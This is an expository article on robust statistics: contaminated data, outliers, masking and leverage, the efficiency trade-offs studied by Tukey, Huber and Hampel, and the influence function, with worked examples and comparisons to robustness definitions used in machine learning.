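# Robust statistics and the robustness of machine learning models

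## Estimators, outliers and contaminated data

Robust statistics studies how far an estimate moves when some of the data, or some of the assumptions behind the method, are wrong, and designs methods whose results move little. The field took shape in the 1950s and 1960s around small problems, such as finding the centre of a batch of measurements. The same concern now arises in machine learning, where the estimate may be a neural network and the training set too large for anyone to read through. Bad data are common in both settings. *A survey of robust statistics* (Morgenthaler, 2007) gives the examples of a catalyst at too high a concentration and a value written down wrongly, and adds that the possibilities are endless.

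Suppose nine readings of one quantity are 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. Their mean and their median (the middle value in sorted order) are both 10.0. If someone types 10.3 as 103, the mean jumps to 20.3, about twice any of the eight good readings, while the median stays at 10.0. The mean gives every reading a weight of 1/9, so an error of 92.7 in one of them moves it by 92.7/9 = 10.3, and an error ten times as large would move it ten times as far. The median depends on the bad reading only through its rank, which is unchanged because 103 is still the largest of the nine.

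### Estimators as functions of a distribution

An estimator is a rule that turns a data set into a number, a vector or a fitted model. The mean and the median are estimators of location, and the standard deviation is an estimator of scale (how widely the data spread). Least squares is an estimator that returns the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the gap between an observed response and the fitted one. Training a neural network is also an estimator. It turns a training set into a set of weights, and the resulting predictor is a learned model.

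In theory, it is useful to write an estimator as a function of the data's distribution F instead of a sample. Statisticians call this a statistical functional, T(F). The mean is T(F) = ∫ x dF(x), and the median is T(F) = F⁻¹(1/2), the point with half the probability on either side. Applying these functionals to the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each of n observations, gives the usual sample mean and median. Training a model can be written the same way, with T(F) as the parameter vector θ that minimises the expected loss E_F[ℓ(θ, ξ)], where ℓ(θ, ξ) is the loss of θ on an example ξ. One can then study the estimator separately from the random variation in any one sample, for instance by measuring how far T(F) is from T(G) when the data come from F but the distribution of interest is G.

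### The contamination model

To answer that, one needs some description of how F and G differ. The usual one is the contamination model,

F = (1 − ε)G + εH,

where G is the distribution of interest, H is arbitrary and ε is the contamination fraction, the share of the data that is bad. Each observation comes from G with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from H, and nothing on it tells the analyst which. The model asks for very little. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics, Part 1*, a set of lecture slides, stresses that the analyst neither models the process behind the outliers nor knows their proportion in advance.

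For the mean, T(F) = (1 − ε)T(G) + εT(H), so the error is ε(T(H) − T(G)). Since H can have any mean, the error is unbounded for every positive ε. The fraction ε is a probability, so the share of bad values in a small sample can differ from it. At ε = 0.1, nine draws contain no bad values about 39% of the time. The misprinted batch has one bad value in nine, or 11%.

The available figures, collected by Hampel (1973) in *Robust Estimation*, suggest that 11% is not far-fetched. One engineer put the share of "wild shots" in engineering data at about 10%, a spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected. One industrial statistician knew of a set of about 3,000 points with nothing visibly wrong, but cited it as rather exceptional. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values are "the rule rather than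 the exception". These reports are scattered, half a century old and sometimes second-hand, so they establish little more than an order of magnitude.

Data can depart from a model because of blunders, but also because measuring instruments round their readings or because the model may have been only an approximation from the start. The mixture describes tails longer than the normal distribution's well enough, with H as the source of the extra extreme values. It describes rounding badly, because rounding moves every observation slightly.

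The formula also does not specify what counts as one observation. Suppose an experimental run records d variables, and each is wrong independently with probability ε. The chance that the whole run is clean is (1 − ε)^d. For ε = 20%, Morgenthaler calculates that 33% of runs are clean when d = 5 but only 1.1% when d = 20. An analyst who treats whole runs as either clean or contaminated therefore has almost no clean runs when d = 20, although 80% of the individual values are correct.

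Contamination in this sense happens before the estimate is made. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish it from errors that arise later, when a finished model is used on data unlike its training data. Contaminated training data is therefore a different problem from an input perturbation, which changes what the model receives in use, although people call protection against either one "robustness".

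### What makes an observation an outlier

An outlier is an observation that does not fit the pattern of the majority, whether or not it is an error. Rousseeuw gives the example of ten annual incomes, expressed as natural logarithms. Nine lie between 9.52 and 10.47, and the tenth is 15.21. In dollars, the nine centre on roughly $21,000 and the tenth is about $4 million. The tenth income may be correct, but it is an outlier relative to a normal model for the other nine. Rousseeuw grants that all ten could have come from a single long-tailed distribution; deciding between the two explanations would take a much bigger sample. An estimate of the whole population's average income has to include the millionaires, and Hampel names income distributions as a case where robust methods may not apply.

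So whether a point counts as an outlier depends on what one takes G to be. This causes little trouble with repeated readings of one quantity, since each reading can be compared with the others. In regression, every observation has its own input values, and there may be no others like it. Morgenthaler points out that the analyst has to trust some part of the model, for instance that the relation is a straight line, before calling any point an outlier. He finds this awkward for a field meant to rely less on models, and the solution he describes is to take some assumptions at face value and relax the rest.

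### Masking, leverage and swamping

Finding and removing outliers can fail because of masking, in which outliers distort the fit so much that they no longer stand out from it. For example, a common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, but it misses the misprint in the nine readings. The misprint raises the standard deviation from 0.21 to 31.0 and pulls the mean towards itself, so it lies only (103 − 20.3)/31.0 = 2.67 standard deviations from the mean.

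No larger misprint would have helped. Let d be the distance of one value from the mean of n values. Deviations from the mean sum to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations sum to −d, and their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1), which happens when they are all equal. The total sum of squares, (n − 1)s² for standard deviation s, is therefore at least d² + d²/(n − 1) = d²n/(n − 1). Rearranging gives

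|d|/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

In a sample of nine, the largest possible z-score is 8/3, or 2.67, so even a reading of a million would score 2.67. The three-sigma rule cannot flag anything in a sample smaller than 11. In Rousseeuw's sample of ten incomes, the maximum is 2.85, and the $4 million income has a z-score of 2.8.

Grubbs' test, which the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes, uses the same ratio of largest deviation to standard deviation, but its cut-off depends on n and is lower for small samples. At the 5% level with nine readings, the cut-off is about 2.22, so the test flags the 103. If the 10.2 is also misprinted, as 102, the mean rises to 30.5 and the standard deviation to 40.8. The largest score is then only 1.78, and the test flags neither bad value.

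A measure of spread that the bad values cannot inflate works better. The median absolute deviation is the median of the readings' distances from their median. It is 0.1 for the clean readings and stays at 0.1 with one or two misprints. Multiplying it by 1.483 gives 0.148, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normal. In units of 0.148, the 103 lies more than 600 units from the median, while 9.6, the most distant good reading, lies 2.7 units away, inside the usual cut-offs of 3 or 3.5.

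Regression is also vulnerable to leverage points, which are observations whose input values lie far from the rest. Suppose the nine readings belong to instrument settings 1 to 9, in the order listed. Least squares gives a nearly flat line with slope 0.075, and every reading lies within 0.1 of it. If the typist shifts the decimal point in both entries of the last row, setting 9 with reading 10.3 becomes setting 90 with reading 103, and the slope rises to 1.08. The new line misses the bad point by only 0.49 and the eight good readings by between 0.52 and 3.6. Discarding every reading more than 0.5 from the line would therefore remove all eight good readings and keep the bad one.

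Swamping is the rejection of good observations because bad ones have distorted the fit. It often occurs together with masking, as it does here. Analysts call a leverage point bad when it departs from the relation that most observations follow, as well as having inputs far from the rest. A reading of about 16.4 at setting 90 would be a harmless leverage point, because it would lie on the clean line.

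Chemists who analyse data with many variables routinely meet both effects, and Filzmoser, Serneels and Maronna (2020) discuss them in the opening section of their handbook chapter, *Robust multivariate methods in Chemometrics*. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) reports bad leverage points in a data set relating the chemical inputs of a foam to its physical properties. One of them, observation 110, remained after the analysts corrected the data, as did several observations with outlying responses only. The analysts found no chemical or physical mechanism to explain these points.

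In real data like these, nobody knows which observations are bad, so simulations are useful. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) simulates 200 cases, the first 20 of which are outliers. Classical regression is pulled towards the outliers, so it fails to flag them and wrongly flags many clean cases. The paper's new robust method avoids both errors. This is a single illustration designed by the method's inventors, but it shows that 10% contamination can make classical outlier detection unreliable even in a reasonably large sample.

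Robust statisticians learned to fit the data first and look for outliers afterwards. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) describes the aim as a fit close to the one the analyst would have found without the outliers. The outliers are then the points with large distances or residuals from that fit.

### Efficiency and the rise of the field

The median resists bad data well, but the mean is still worth using because it is more efficient for normal data. An estimator's efficiency is its precision on clean data relative to the best possible estimator. For n normal observations with standard deviation σ, the mean has variance σ²/n, and no unbiased estimator does better. In large samples the median has variance 1/(4n g²), where g is the density at the centre. For the normal distribution g = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is πσ²/(2n). Its efficiency is therefore 2/π, or about 64%,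 which means the median of 100 clean observations is about as precise as the mean of 64.

For a long time, statisticians settled arguments about estimators by calculating their efficiency for normal data. Around 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington preferred to measure spread by the mean deviation, the average absolute distance from the centre. Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 by showing that, for normal data, it is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation.

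Practitioners went on discarding outliers anyway. Morgenthaler counts outlier rejection as the first generation of robust methods, and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values at each end, goes back at least to an anonymous article of 1821. George Box, a British statistician, wrote in 1953 of the "robustness" of some tests to non-normality, and noted that tests for equal variances lack it. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, thinks this may be the word's first appearance in the literature. Box held that robustness matters more in practice than maximizing a test's power.

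John Tukey, at Princeton, turned the question from tests to the precision of estimators. In his 1960 paper on contaminated distributions, he asked whether Fisher's 88% rises or falls when a normal population is mixed with a little of another normal population that has the same mean and three times the standard deviation. This is the contamination model with G = N(0, 1) and H = N(0, 9). *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) gives formulas for this mixture, which yield the following large-sample values.

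| Contamination fraction ε | Efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 0.175% | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 1.20 |
| 1% | 1.44 |
| 5% | 2.03 |
| 10% | 1.90 |

The ranking flips at about 0.18%, fewer than two observations in a thousand. At 1% the standard deviation needs 44% more data to match the mean deviation. (Accounts differ on the figure Tukey printed: Gerstenberger and Vogel give it as 0.008, Kafadar as 0.018. The corrected value of 0.0018 is due to Peter Huber.)

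The sampling error of the standard deviation depends on the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the data, and an observation from the wide population contributes 81 times as much to that average as an ordinary one. At ε = 0.00175, contamination increases the population's variance by 1.4% but its fourth moment by 14%. The sampling error of the mean deviation hardly changes because it depends only on second moments.

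The problem unsettled statisticians because they could not have seen it coming. A sample with so little contamination is virtually impossible to tell from a normal one. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, points out that Simon Newcomb had used such mixtures in 1886 and that Eddington had noticed the practical merit of the mean deviation. He credits Tukey with recognising the general fault, that standard methods are extremely sensitive to departures that look negligible.

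Estimates of location are less affected. Under the same mixture, the mean has variance (1 + 8ε)/n, and at ε = 0.1 its efficiency falls to about 70%, roughly equal to the median's. According to Hampel, a mean that trims 6% keeps an efficiency of roughly 95% or better for contamination from 0 to 10%, so most of the protection can be had with very little loss of efficiency.

Real measurements give results similar to those from Tukey's mixture. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys studied nine long series of careful observations and found that the errors resembled t-distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom, which have somewhat longer tails than the normal distribution. Hampel puts the efficiency of the mean for such errors between 80% and 93%, and that of the standard deviation between 40% and 83%.

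An estimator can stay efficient under mild contamination and still be badly distorted by one gross error, and the mean deviation is an example. For the nine readings, its value measured from the median rises from 0.16 to 10.5 when the misprint is introduced.

Tukey left the general theory to others, and Huber began it in 1964. He took the contamination model with a normal G and looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance over all symmetric H, which turned out to be a compromise between the mean and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the founding paper of a stability theory of statistical procedures, because it contains the first encompassing mathematical definitions of a model that holds only approximately. Hampel's own 1968 thesis treated estimators as functionals T(F) and looked for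 ones that are continuous, and where possible differentiable, in F. The mean is not continuous, because distributions arbitrarily close to G can have means arbitrarily far from that of G.

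## What it means to call an estimator or a model robust

Every statistical method rests on assumptions that nobody takes to be exactly true, such as independent readings or normal errors. According to Huber and Ronchetti's textbook *Robust Statistics* (2009), people usually justify this by appealing to a vague principle of continuity, that a minor error in the model should cause only a small error in the conclusions. Informally, a method is robust if this principle holds for it. The principle fails in Tukey's comparison of the standard deviation with the mean deviation.

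Huber and Ronchetti briefly define robustness as "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions". *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) quotes a slightly different definition from George Box in 1979, in which a robust procedure gives answers that are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions".

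Box limits the departures to realistic ones, and Huber and Ronchetti limit them to small ones. Typing 103 for 10.3 is certainly realistic. Whether it is small depends on whether we measure the size of the error, which is 92.7, or the share of readings affected, which is one in nine. Robust statisticians treat errors of any size as a small departure if they affect a small enough share of the data. They also count rounding as small, since it changes every reading only slightly.

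Either wording could apply to any assumption. Most of the theory concerns the shape of the distribution, which Huber and Ronchetti call both the most important case and the best understood. They add that much less is known about what happens when the other standard assumptions fail.

### Huber's three requirements

Huber's book also contains a list of what a good procedure should achieve, which Cook, in *Robust statistics*, an online note, reproduces. In paraphrase:

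1. Efficiency at the assumed model should be reasonably good, ideally close to the best possible.
2. Small deviations from the model should harm performance only slightly.
3. Somewhat larger deviations should not cause a catastrophe.

Loh's (2023) lecture slides, *Robust statistics*, call these efficiency, stability and breakdown. The slides suggest measuring an estimate's performance by its asymptotic variance (its variance in large samples), and a test's performance by its level (the rate of false alarms) and power (the chance of detecting a real effect).

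The table applies the requirements to three estimators of location. The stability column uses Tukey's mixture, in which a few observations come from a population three times as wide. The efficiency and stability figures are for large samples, with a ninth of the observations trimmed from each end for the middle seven.

| Estimator | Efficiency for normal data | Rise in variance with 1% from the wide population | Nine readings, one misprint | Nine readings, two misprints |
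|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 8% | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| Mean of the middle seven | 94% | 2% | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| Median | 64% | 1.3% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The mean's variance rises by only 8% because Tukey's wide population is fairly mild. The same 1% of contamination raises the relative sampling variance of the standard deviation by 81%. If H can be any distribution, the mean's variance has no upper limit. Trimming one reading from each end reduces efficiency only slightly and handles one misprint, but a second misprint on the same side ruins the estimate. The median handles both misprints but loses 36% in efficiency.

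So the requirements conflict, and phrases like "reasonably good" do not specify how to trade them off. Someone who expects one typing error a year might choose the middle seven, while someone with a careless typist might choose the median. Cook accepts that the three requirements, as stated, are not objective properties, although robustness can be quantified objectively in particular contexts.

Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, argues that procedures that are optimal at an ideal model are notoriously unstable just outside it. His 1964 estimator therefore minimizes the worst-case variance, giving up a little efficiency at the ideal model to remain stable near it.

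What counts as a small deviation depends on the sample size. Huber points out that 1% contamination has entirely different effects in samples of 10 and 1,000, where the expected numbers of bad values are 0.1 and 10. He suggests a rough boundary of order 1/√n, because standard goodness-of-fit tests can only just detect deviations of that size. That is of the order of 10% for 100 observations and 1% for 10,000. Huber wants robustness to insure against smaller deviations and analysts to deal with larger ones through diagnostics and better models, so his approach works only if they run the diagnostics.

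### Describing the majority of the data

Applied scientists often describe the aim differently. *Robust statistics in data analysis* (Daszykowski, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2007) gives it as building models and estimates that describe the majority of the data well. The paper introduces the basic concepts of robust methods to chemometricians, who analyse chemical measurements statistically, because they widely use least squares models to explore and model data, and outliers affect all of these models.

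Such a fit also identifies the outliers, which Daszykowski and colleagues consider essential for proper modelling and for understanding why an outlying sample is unusual. *Robust Statistics* treats deviations mainly as a threat to the estimate, but for a chemist the unusual sample may be the most interesting one in the batch. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* likewise notes that outliers may contain valuable information.

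Describing the majority of the data is not always the right goal. Kunsch considers robust estimators for credibility theory, which insurers use to set premiums from past claims. These estimators are good candidates for handling exceptionally large claims, but credibility theory has to account for all the data, because insurers must pay the large claims too. A premium based only on typical claims would be too low.

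Huber reports that in the 1970s, under Tukey's influence, many people came to expect robust procedures to perform well for as wide a range of heavy-tailed distributions as possible. He prefers the original meaning of robustness, and regards stability in the neighbourhood of a parametric model (one with a specified form, such as the normal) as the most important requirement.

The disagreement matters when a lot of the data is bad. If 30% of the samples in a chemical data set come from a faulty batch, a chemist can reasonably want a fit to the remaining majority. But 30% is not a small deviation, so on Huber's view it falls under the third requirement, which is only that the deviation not cause a catastrophe.

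### Hampel's continuity condition

Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, made the continuity principle exact. He used the Prokhorov distance between distributions, π(F, G), because it treats both gross errors and rounding as small. This distance is the smallest δ for which one can pair observations from F with observations from G so that at most a share δ of the pairs differ by more than δ.

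Typing 103 for 10.3 changes one reading in nine, so the distance between the clean batch and the mistyped one is 1/9. It would still be 1/9 if the typist had entered a million. An instrument that rounds to the nearest 0.1 moves every reading by at most 0.05, so the distance between the exact and rounded batches is at most 0.05.

Now let L_F(T_n) be the distribution of the estimate when the n observations come from F. The estimator is qualitatively robust at G if for every η > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every F and every sample size n,

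π(F, G) < δ implies π(L_F(T_n), L_G(T_n)) < η.

The distribution of the estimate changes as little as desired if the change in the distribution of the data is smaller than some δ, and the same δ works for all sample sizes.

The condition on sample sizes excludes the mean. Suppose 0.1% of observations are bad, and each bad observation equals one billion. With nine readings, 99.1% of samples contain no bad value, so the distribution of the mean hardly changes. With 1,000 readings, about 63% of samples contain at least one, and each bad value adds about a million to the mean. With less contamination, the same thing happens at a larger n, so no single δ is small enough for every n.

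Hampel proved that continuity of the functional T(F) is enough for qualitative robustness. The median is continuous at any distribution G with a single middle point, such as the normal distribution. It is not continuous if G has half its probability near 10, half near 20 and none in between, because shifting 0.1% of the probability from one cluster to the other can move the median from near 10 to near 20. Strictly speaking, then, whether an estimator is robust depends on the distribution.

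Qualitative robustness is a fairly weak yes-or-no property. A trimmed mean that drops only one observation in 100,000 from each end has it, although 1% contamination can move that estimate arbitrarily far. *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2016) extends the idea to general statistical models and explains how to classify certain estimators by their degree of robustness. The older and more widely used measures of robustness are the influence function, which gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at one point, and the breakdown point, which Hampel's 1971 paper also defined.

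### An estimator that always answers 7

An estimator can be useless and still satisfy Box's wording, Huber and Ronchetti's short definition and Hampel's condition. The estimator T(F) = 7 for every F returns 7 for the nine clean readings, the misprinted ones and any other data set, so it is insensitive to every departure from every assumption.

Huber's requirement of efficiency should exclude the constant estimator, but only if the comparison is limited to estimators of the right quantity. If efficiency meant low variance alone, the constant would be the most efficient, since its variance is zero. Statisticians therefore usually add Fisher consistency, which means that T(G_θ) = θ for every θ, where G_θ is the assumed distribution with true value θ. The mean and the median satisfy this for normal data, but the constant satisfies the equation only when θ is 7. If the true value is 10, the constant's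 squared error is 9, while the mean of nine clean readings has an expected squared error of about 0.005.

The words "for every θ" matter for efficiency too, as an example by the statistician Joseph Hodges shows. For normal data with standard deviation 1, Hodges' estimator is the sample mean x̄ when |x̄| ≥ n^(−1/4) and x̄/2 otherwise. In the limit of large samples, it has the same variance as the mean at every θ except zero, where its variance is a quarter of the mean's. Huber uses this example to argue that the traditional definition of asymptotic efficiency is conceptually inadequate.

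The improvement has a drawback: at any actual sample size, the estimator does badly for some values of θ. With 10,000 observations, the cut-off is 0.1 and the mean has a standard error of 0.01. If θ = 0.08, the estimator nearly always halves the mean and returns about 0.04, an error of four standard errors. To rule this out, Huber requires a bound that holds for all θ at once from some sample size onwards.

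Definitions from a recent tutorial for engineers give another way to rule out the constant estimator. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, start from a bound on how far the estimate can move,

‖T(F) − T(G)‖ ≤ lε whenever d(F, G) ≤ ε,

where d is a distance between distributions and l measures the sensitivity, with smaller values meaning more robust. This is stronger than continuity because it limits the rate of change. The constant estimator satisfies it with l = 0, the best possible score. For decisions in general, Wang and colleagues describe the corresponding property as "purely" robust, and warn that it does not guarantee good performance.

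They solve this by comparing the result with the truth, or with the best result that someone who knew the truth could get. For estimation, this means choosing the estimator T* that minimises the largest value of ‖T*(F) − T(G)‖ over every permitted G and every F within ε of it, where T(G) is the quantity of interest. The constant estimator 7 now has an error of |7 − T(G)| even when ε = 0, and if T(G) can be any number, its worst error is infinite.

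The median does well by this standard. Let G be normal with centre θ and standard deviation σ, and let ε be the contamination fraction. The worst contamination puts all the bad values far out on one side. If they are on the right, the median t of the mixture satisfies (1 − ε)G(t) = 1/2, so

t = θ + σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At ε = 10% the shift is 0.14σ. For every smaller ε it is at most 1.4εσ, so l = 1.4σ is enough over this range. For the mean, no finite l would do.

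### Stable predictions and stable accuracy

A trained network may have millions of weights, and quite different sets of weights can produce the same predictions. Definitions in machine learning therefore usually concern a model's predictions or its accuracy. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines robustness as a model's ability to maintain stable predictive performance when the input data change. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same definition, but requires the tester to specify the changes.

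Both definitions concern changes to a finished model's inputs, rather than the contaminated training data studied in classical robust statistics. Software tools also use the machine learning sense of robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source tools for testing robustness, released between 2016 and 2025, most of which focus on deep learning and on attacks that alter a finished model's inputs.

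Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, compare how different communities use the word "robust" and conclude that the meanings "overlap only a little". In machine learning it can mean resistance to attackers, or stability when the data a model is applied to differ from its training data. For traditional statisticians it concerns outliers and imperfect assumptions. These meanings overlap somewhat because the attacks Schenk and Kern list include poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data.

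A classifier that always predicts the same class is the counterpart of the constant estimator. If 90% of the cases belong to that class, the classifier is right 90% of the time, as Schenk and Kern point out in discussing accuracy. It is still right 90% of the time after any change to the inputs that doesn't alter the true classes. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that divides accuracy on altered inputs by accuracy on clean ones, so that 1 means no loss. The classifier scores 1, while a model with 97% accuracy on clean inputs and 92% on altered ones scores only 0.95, although it is more accurate on both.

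Measures based on the predictions alone have the same weakness. Prakash R and colleagues change each observation's inputs slightly K times and record how far the prediction moves. With ŷ_i as the original prediction and ŷ_ik as the prediction after the k-th change, they compute

√( (1/K) Σ_k (ŷ_ik − ŷ_i)² )

for each observation and average over the data set. Any constant model scores zero, which is the best possible value. Prakash R and colleagues are aware of this. They expect a good model to be stable under small changes but to respond to large changes in important variables, and they note that a model which does not respond may be underfitted, meaning too simple for the data.

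Ben Braiek and Khomh handle the problem by treating accuracy on new data from the same source as a precondition. If a model fails there, its robustness matters little. This precondition serves the same purpose as Huber's efficiency requirement but is less precise, since nobody knows the best achievable accuracy for most tasks. Schenk and Kern mention a partial remedy, balanced accuracy, which averages the rates of correct predictions in the two classes, so a constant classifier always scores 0.5.

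### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Philosophers of science have proposed a way to put these definitions into a common form. They split a claim of robustness into four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target. Write R for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance. The target is robust if

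d(R, R_do(M=m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d is a distance suited to the target, and R_do(M=m) is the target after someone sets the modifier to m and changes nothing else. The "do" notation comes from the theory of causation.

Ben Braiek and Khomh include a domain and a tolerance in their refined definition of robustness. They observe that the right tolerance depends on the use, and that a model supporting clinical decisions should have a lower tolerance than a spam filter.

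The table fills in the four parts for three examples. The domains and tolerances are illustrative.

| Claim | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median of the nine readings is robust | The estimate, 10.0 | The readings | Any new values for up to two of the nine | 0.1 |
| A network is robust to mislabelled training data | Accuracy on correctly labelled test images | The training labels | Any wrong labels for up to 10% of the training images | 2 percentage points |
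| A classifier is robust to altered images | The predicted class | The image given to the finished model | Any change of at most 3% of the brightness range in each pixel | No change of class |

Replacing two readings moves the median by at most two places in the original order. The third reading is 9.9 and the seventh is 10.1, so the median stays within 0.1 of 10.0. Replacing five readings could move the median beyond any tolerance.

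The claim about mislabelled data is much harder to establish, because each value of the modifier requires training a new network. With 1,000 training images and two classes, there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose which 100 labels to flip. Researchers therefore try a few patterns of errors, often random ones, but an average over random errors does not establish the claim for every m in D. Training also usually involves random choices, so two runs on identical data can differ in accuracy, and a tolerance smaller than that difference would be meaningless.

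Testing an altered image takes only one run of the trained model, but there are far too many possible altered images to test them all, so the difficulty is finding the worst one.

These claims are logically separate, as the regression line from the previous section shows. When the typist entered setting 9 as 90 and its reading as 103, the least squares slope rose from 0.075 to 1.08, so least squares is not robust to contaminated training data. But if the analyst fits the line to clean data and someone later enters a setting that is wrong by 1, the prediction moves by only 0.075, so the fitted line is robust to an input perturbation of that size. Saying only that "the model is robust" is therefore ambiguous, and it is false if it refers to contaminated training data. Robustness to input perturbations does not apply to the median of nine readings, because a finished estimate of location takes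 no inputs.

The four-part definition is harder to apply to contaminated data. It compares the target before and after a change, which is simple when a tester starts with a clean image and alters it. An analyst with contaminated data has only the altered version, and never sees the estimate that clean data would have given. Wang and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to guard against every distribution within ε of the observed one. If the observed distribution lies within ε of the true one, the true one is among them. The analyst still has to choose ε without knowing how much of the data is bad.

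## The influence function: how far one observation moves an estimate

It is easier to guard against every distribution near the observed one if we have some idea of which changes distort the estimate most. The simplest change to study is a change to a single observation. We can hold eight of the nine readings fixed, let the ninth take any value, and see how the estimate moves.

### The sensitivity curve

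Take out one of the two readings of 10.0. The remaining eight have a mean of 10.0 and a median of 10.05, halfway between the two middle readings, 10.0 and 10.1. Now put the ninth reading back with an arbitrary value x. The sensitivity curve is the resulting change in the estimate, divided by the share of the data that x makes up:

SC(x) = [T_n(x₁, …, x_{n−1}, x) − T_{n−1}(x₁, …, x_{n−1})] / (1/n).

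Dividing by 1/n makes samples of different sizes comparable. The mean of the nine values is (80 + x)/9, which differs from 10.0 by (x − 10)/9, so its sensitivity curve is the line x − 10. The median is 10.0 if x is below 10.0, 10.1 if x is above 10.1, and x in between.

| Value of the ninth reading | Curve for the mean | Curve for the median |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −1.0 | −0.45 |
| 10.0 | 0 | −0.45 |
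| 10.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 103 | 93 | 0.45 |

Tukey proposed the curve around 1970. According to Huber, it spread mostly by word of mouth, because Tukey included it in the preliminary version of his book *Exploratory Data Analysis* but not in the printed one.

The curve depends heavily on the data. If we move the 10.3 instead of a 10.0, the median's curve is zero everywhere, because the middle two of the other eight readings are then both 10.0 and the median stays at 10.0 whatever the ninth reading is. In general, the height of the median's curve is n times half the gap between those two middle readings. With an instrument that rounds to 0.1, that gap can be 0 or 0.1 but nothing in between, so the height of 0.45 is partly a result of rounding.

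### The influence function as a limit

Hampel removed this dependence by replacing the sample with a distribution G and the share 1/n with a fraction ε that shrinks to zero. His influence function is

IF(z; T, G) = lim_{ε→0} [T((1 − ε)G + εδ_z) − T(G)] / ε,

where δ_z is the distribution with all its probability at the point z. This is the contamination model with H = δ_z. A small share ε of data at z moves the estimate by roughly ε · IF(z), and one observation among n moves it by roughly IF(z)/n.

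For the mean, let μ = T(G). The contaminated mean is (1 − ε)μ + εz, which exceeds μ by ε(z − μ). Dividing by ε gives

IF(z) = z − μ.

For the median, suppose G has median m and a density f that is continuous and positive there. If z lies above m, the new median t satisfies (1 − ε)G(t) = 1/2, so G(t) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), which is about 1/2 + ε/2 for small ε. Near m, G(t) is also about 1/2 + f(m)(t − m). Equating the two gives t − m ≈ ε/(2f(m)). If z lies below m, the same argument gives a shift of equal size in the other direction, so

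IF(z) = sign(z − m) / (2f(m)).

An M-estimator of location minimises a sum of losses that depend on the residuals x − θ. If ψ is the derivative of the loss, the estimate solves E[ψ(x − θ)] = 0. Under contamination the solution θ_ε satisfies

(1 − ε) E_G[ψ(x − θ_ε)] + ε ψ(z − θ_ε) = 0.

Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The term −E_G[ψ(x − θ)] vanishes, because θ solves the uncontaminated equation, and what remains is ψ(z − θ) minus the derivative of θ_ε times E_G[ψ′(x − θ)]. Hence

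IF(z) = ψ(z − θ) / E_G[ψ′(x − θ)].

Squared loss has ψ(r) = r, which gives the mean's formula. Absolute loss has ψ(r) = sign(r), which jumps by 2 at zero, so the denominator becomes 2f(m), giving the median's formula. The influence function of an M-estimator is therefore its ψ, up to a constant factor. Hampel points out that one can thus read an estimator's local robustness directly from ψ, and can also choose an influence function first and then build an estimator that has it.

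An extreme observation still influences a trimmed mean that leaves it out, because it changes which other observations are left out. For the eight fixed readings, the mean without the lowest and highest values, 9.6 and 10.3, is 10.017. If a ninth reading of 103 is added, it is left out in place of the 10.3, which returns to the average, and the estimate rises to 10.057. A reading of a million has the same effect. The influence function of a trimmed mean is therefore flat but nonzero in the tails. It has the same shape as that of Huber's estimator, whose ψ equals the residual up to a cut-off c and stays at ±c beyond it.

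### Gross errors and small shifts

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function,

γ* = sup_z |IF(z)|.

The gross-error sensitivity γ*, the largest absolute value of the influence function, is infinite for the mean. For the median it is 1/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density at the median m. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has f(m) = 1/(σ√(2π)), so γ* = σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. If 1% of the data is in the worst possible place, the median moves by about 0.0125σ.

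Local-shift sensitivity measures the effect of moving an observation slightly, as rounding does. It is the steepest slope between any two points of the influence function:

λ* = sup_{y≠z} |IF(y) − IF(z)| / |y − z|.

The ranking reverses on this measure. The mean has λ* = 1, while the median's λ* is infinite because its influence function jumps at m. However, a jump in a bounded influence function has only a bounded effect. In the example of nine readings, moving one reading from 10.0 to 10.1 takes the median's sensitivity curve from its lowest to its highest value, but moves the median by only 0.1. Hampel therefore ranks the gross-error sensitivity first in importance, the local-shift sensitivity second, and the rejection point third. The rejection point is the distance beyond which an observation has no influence.

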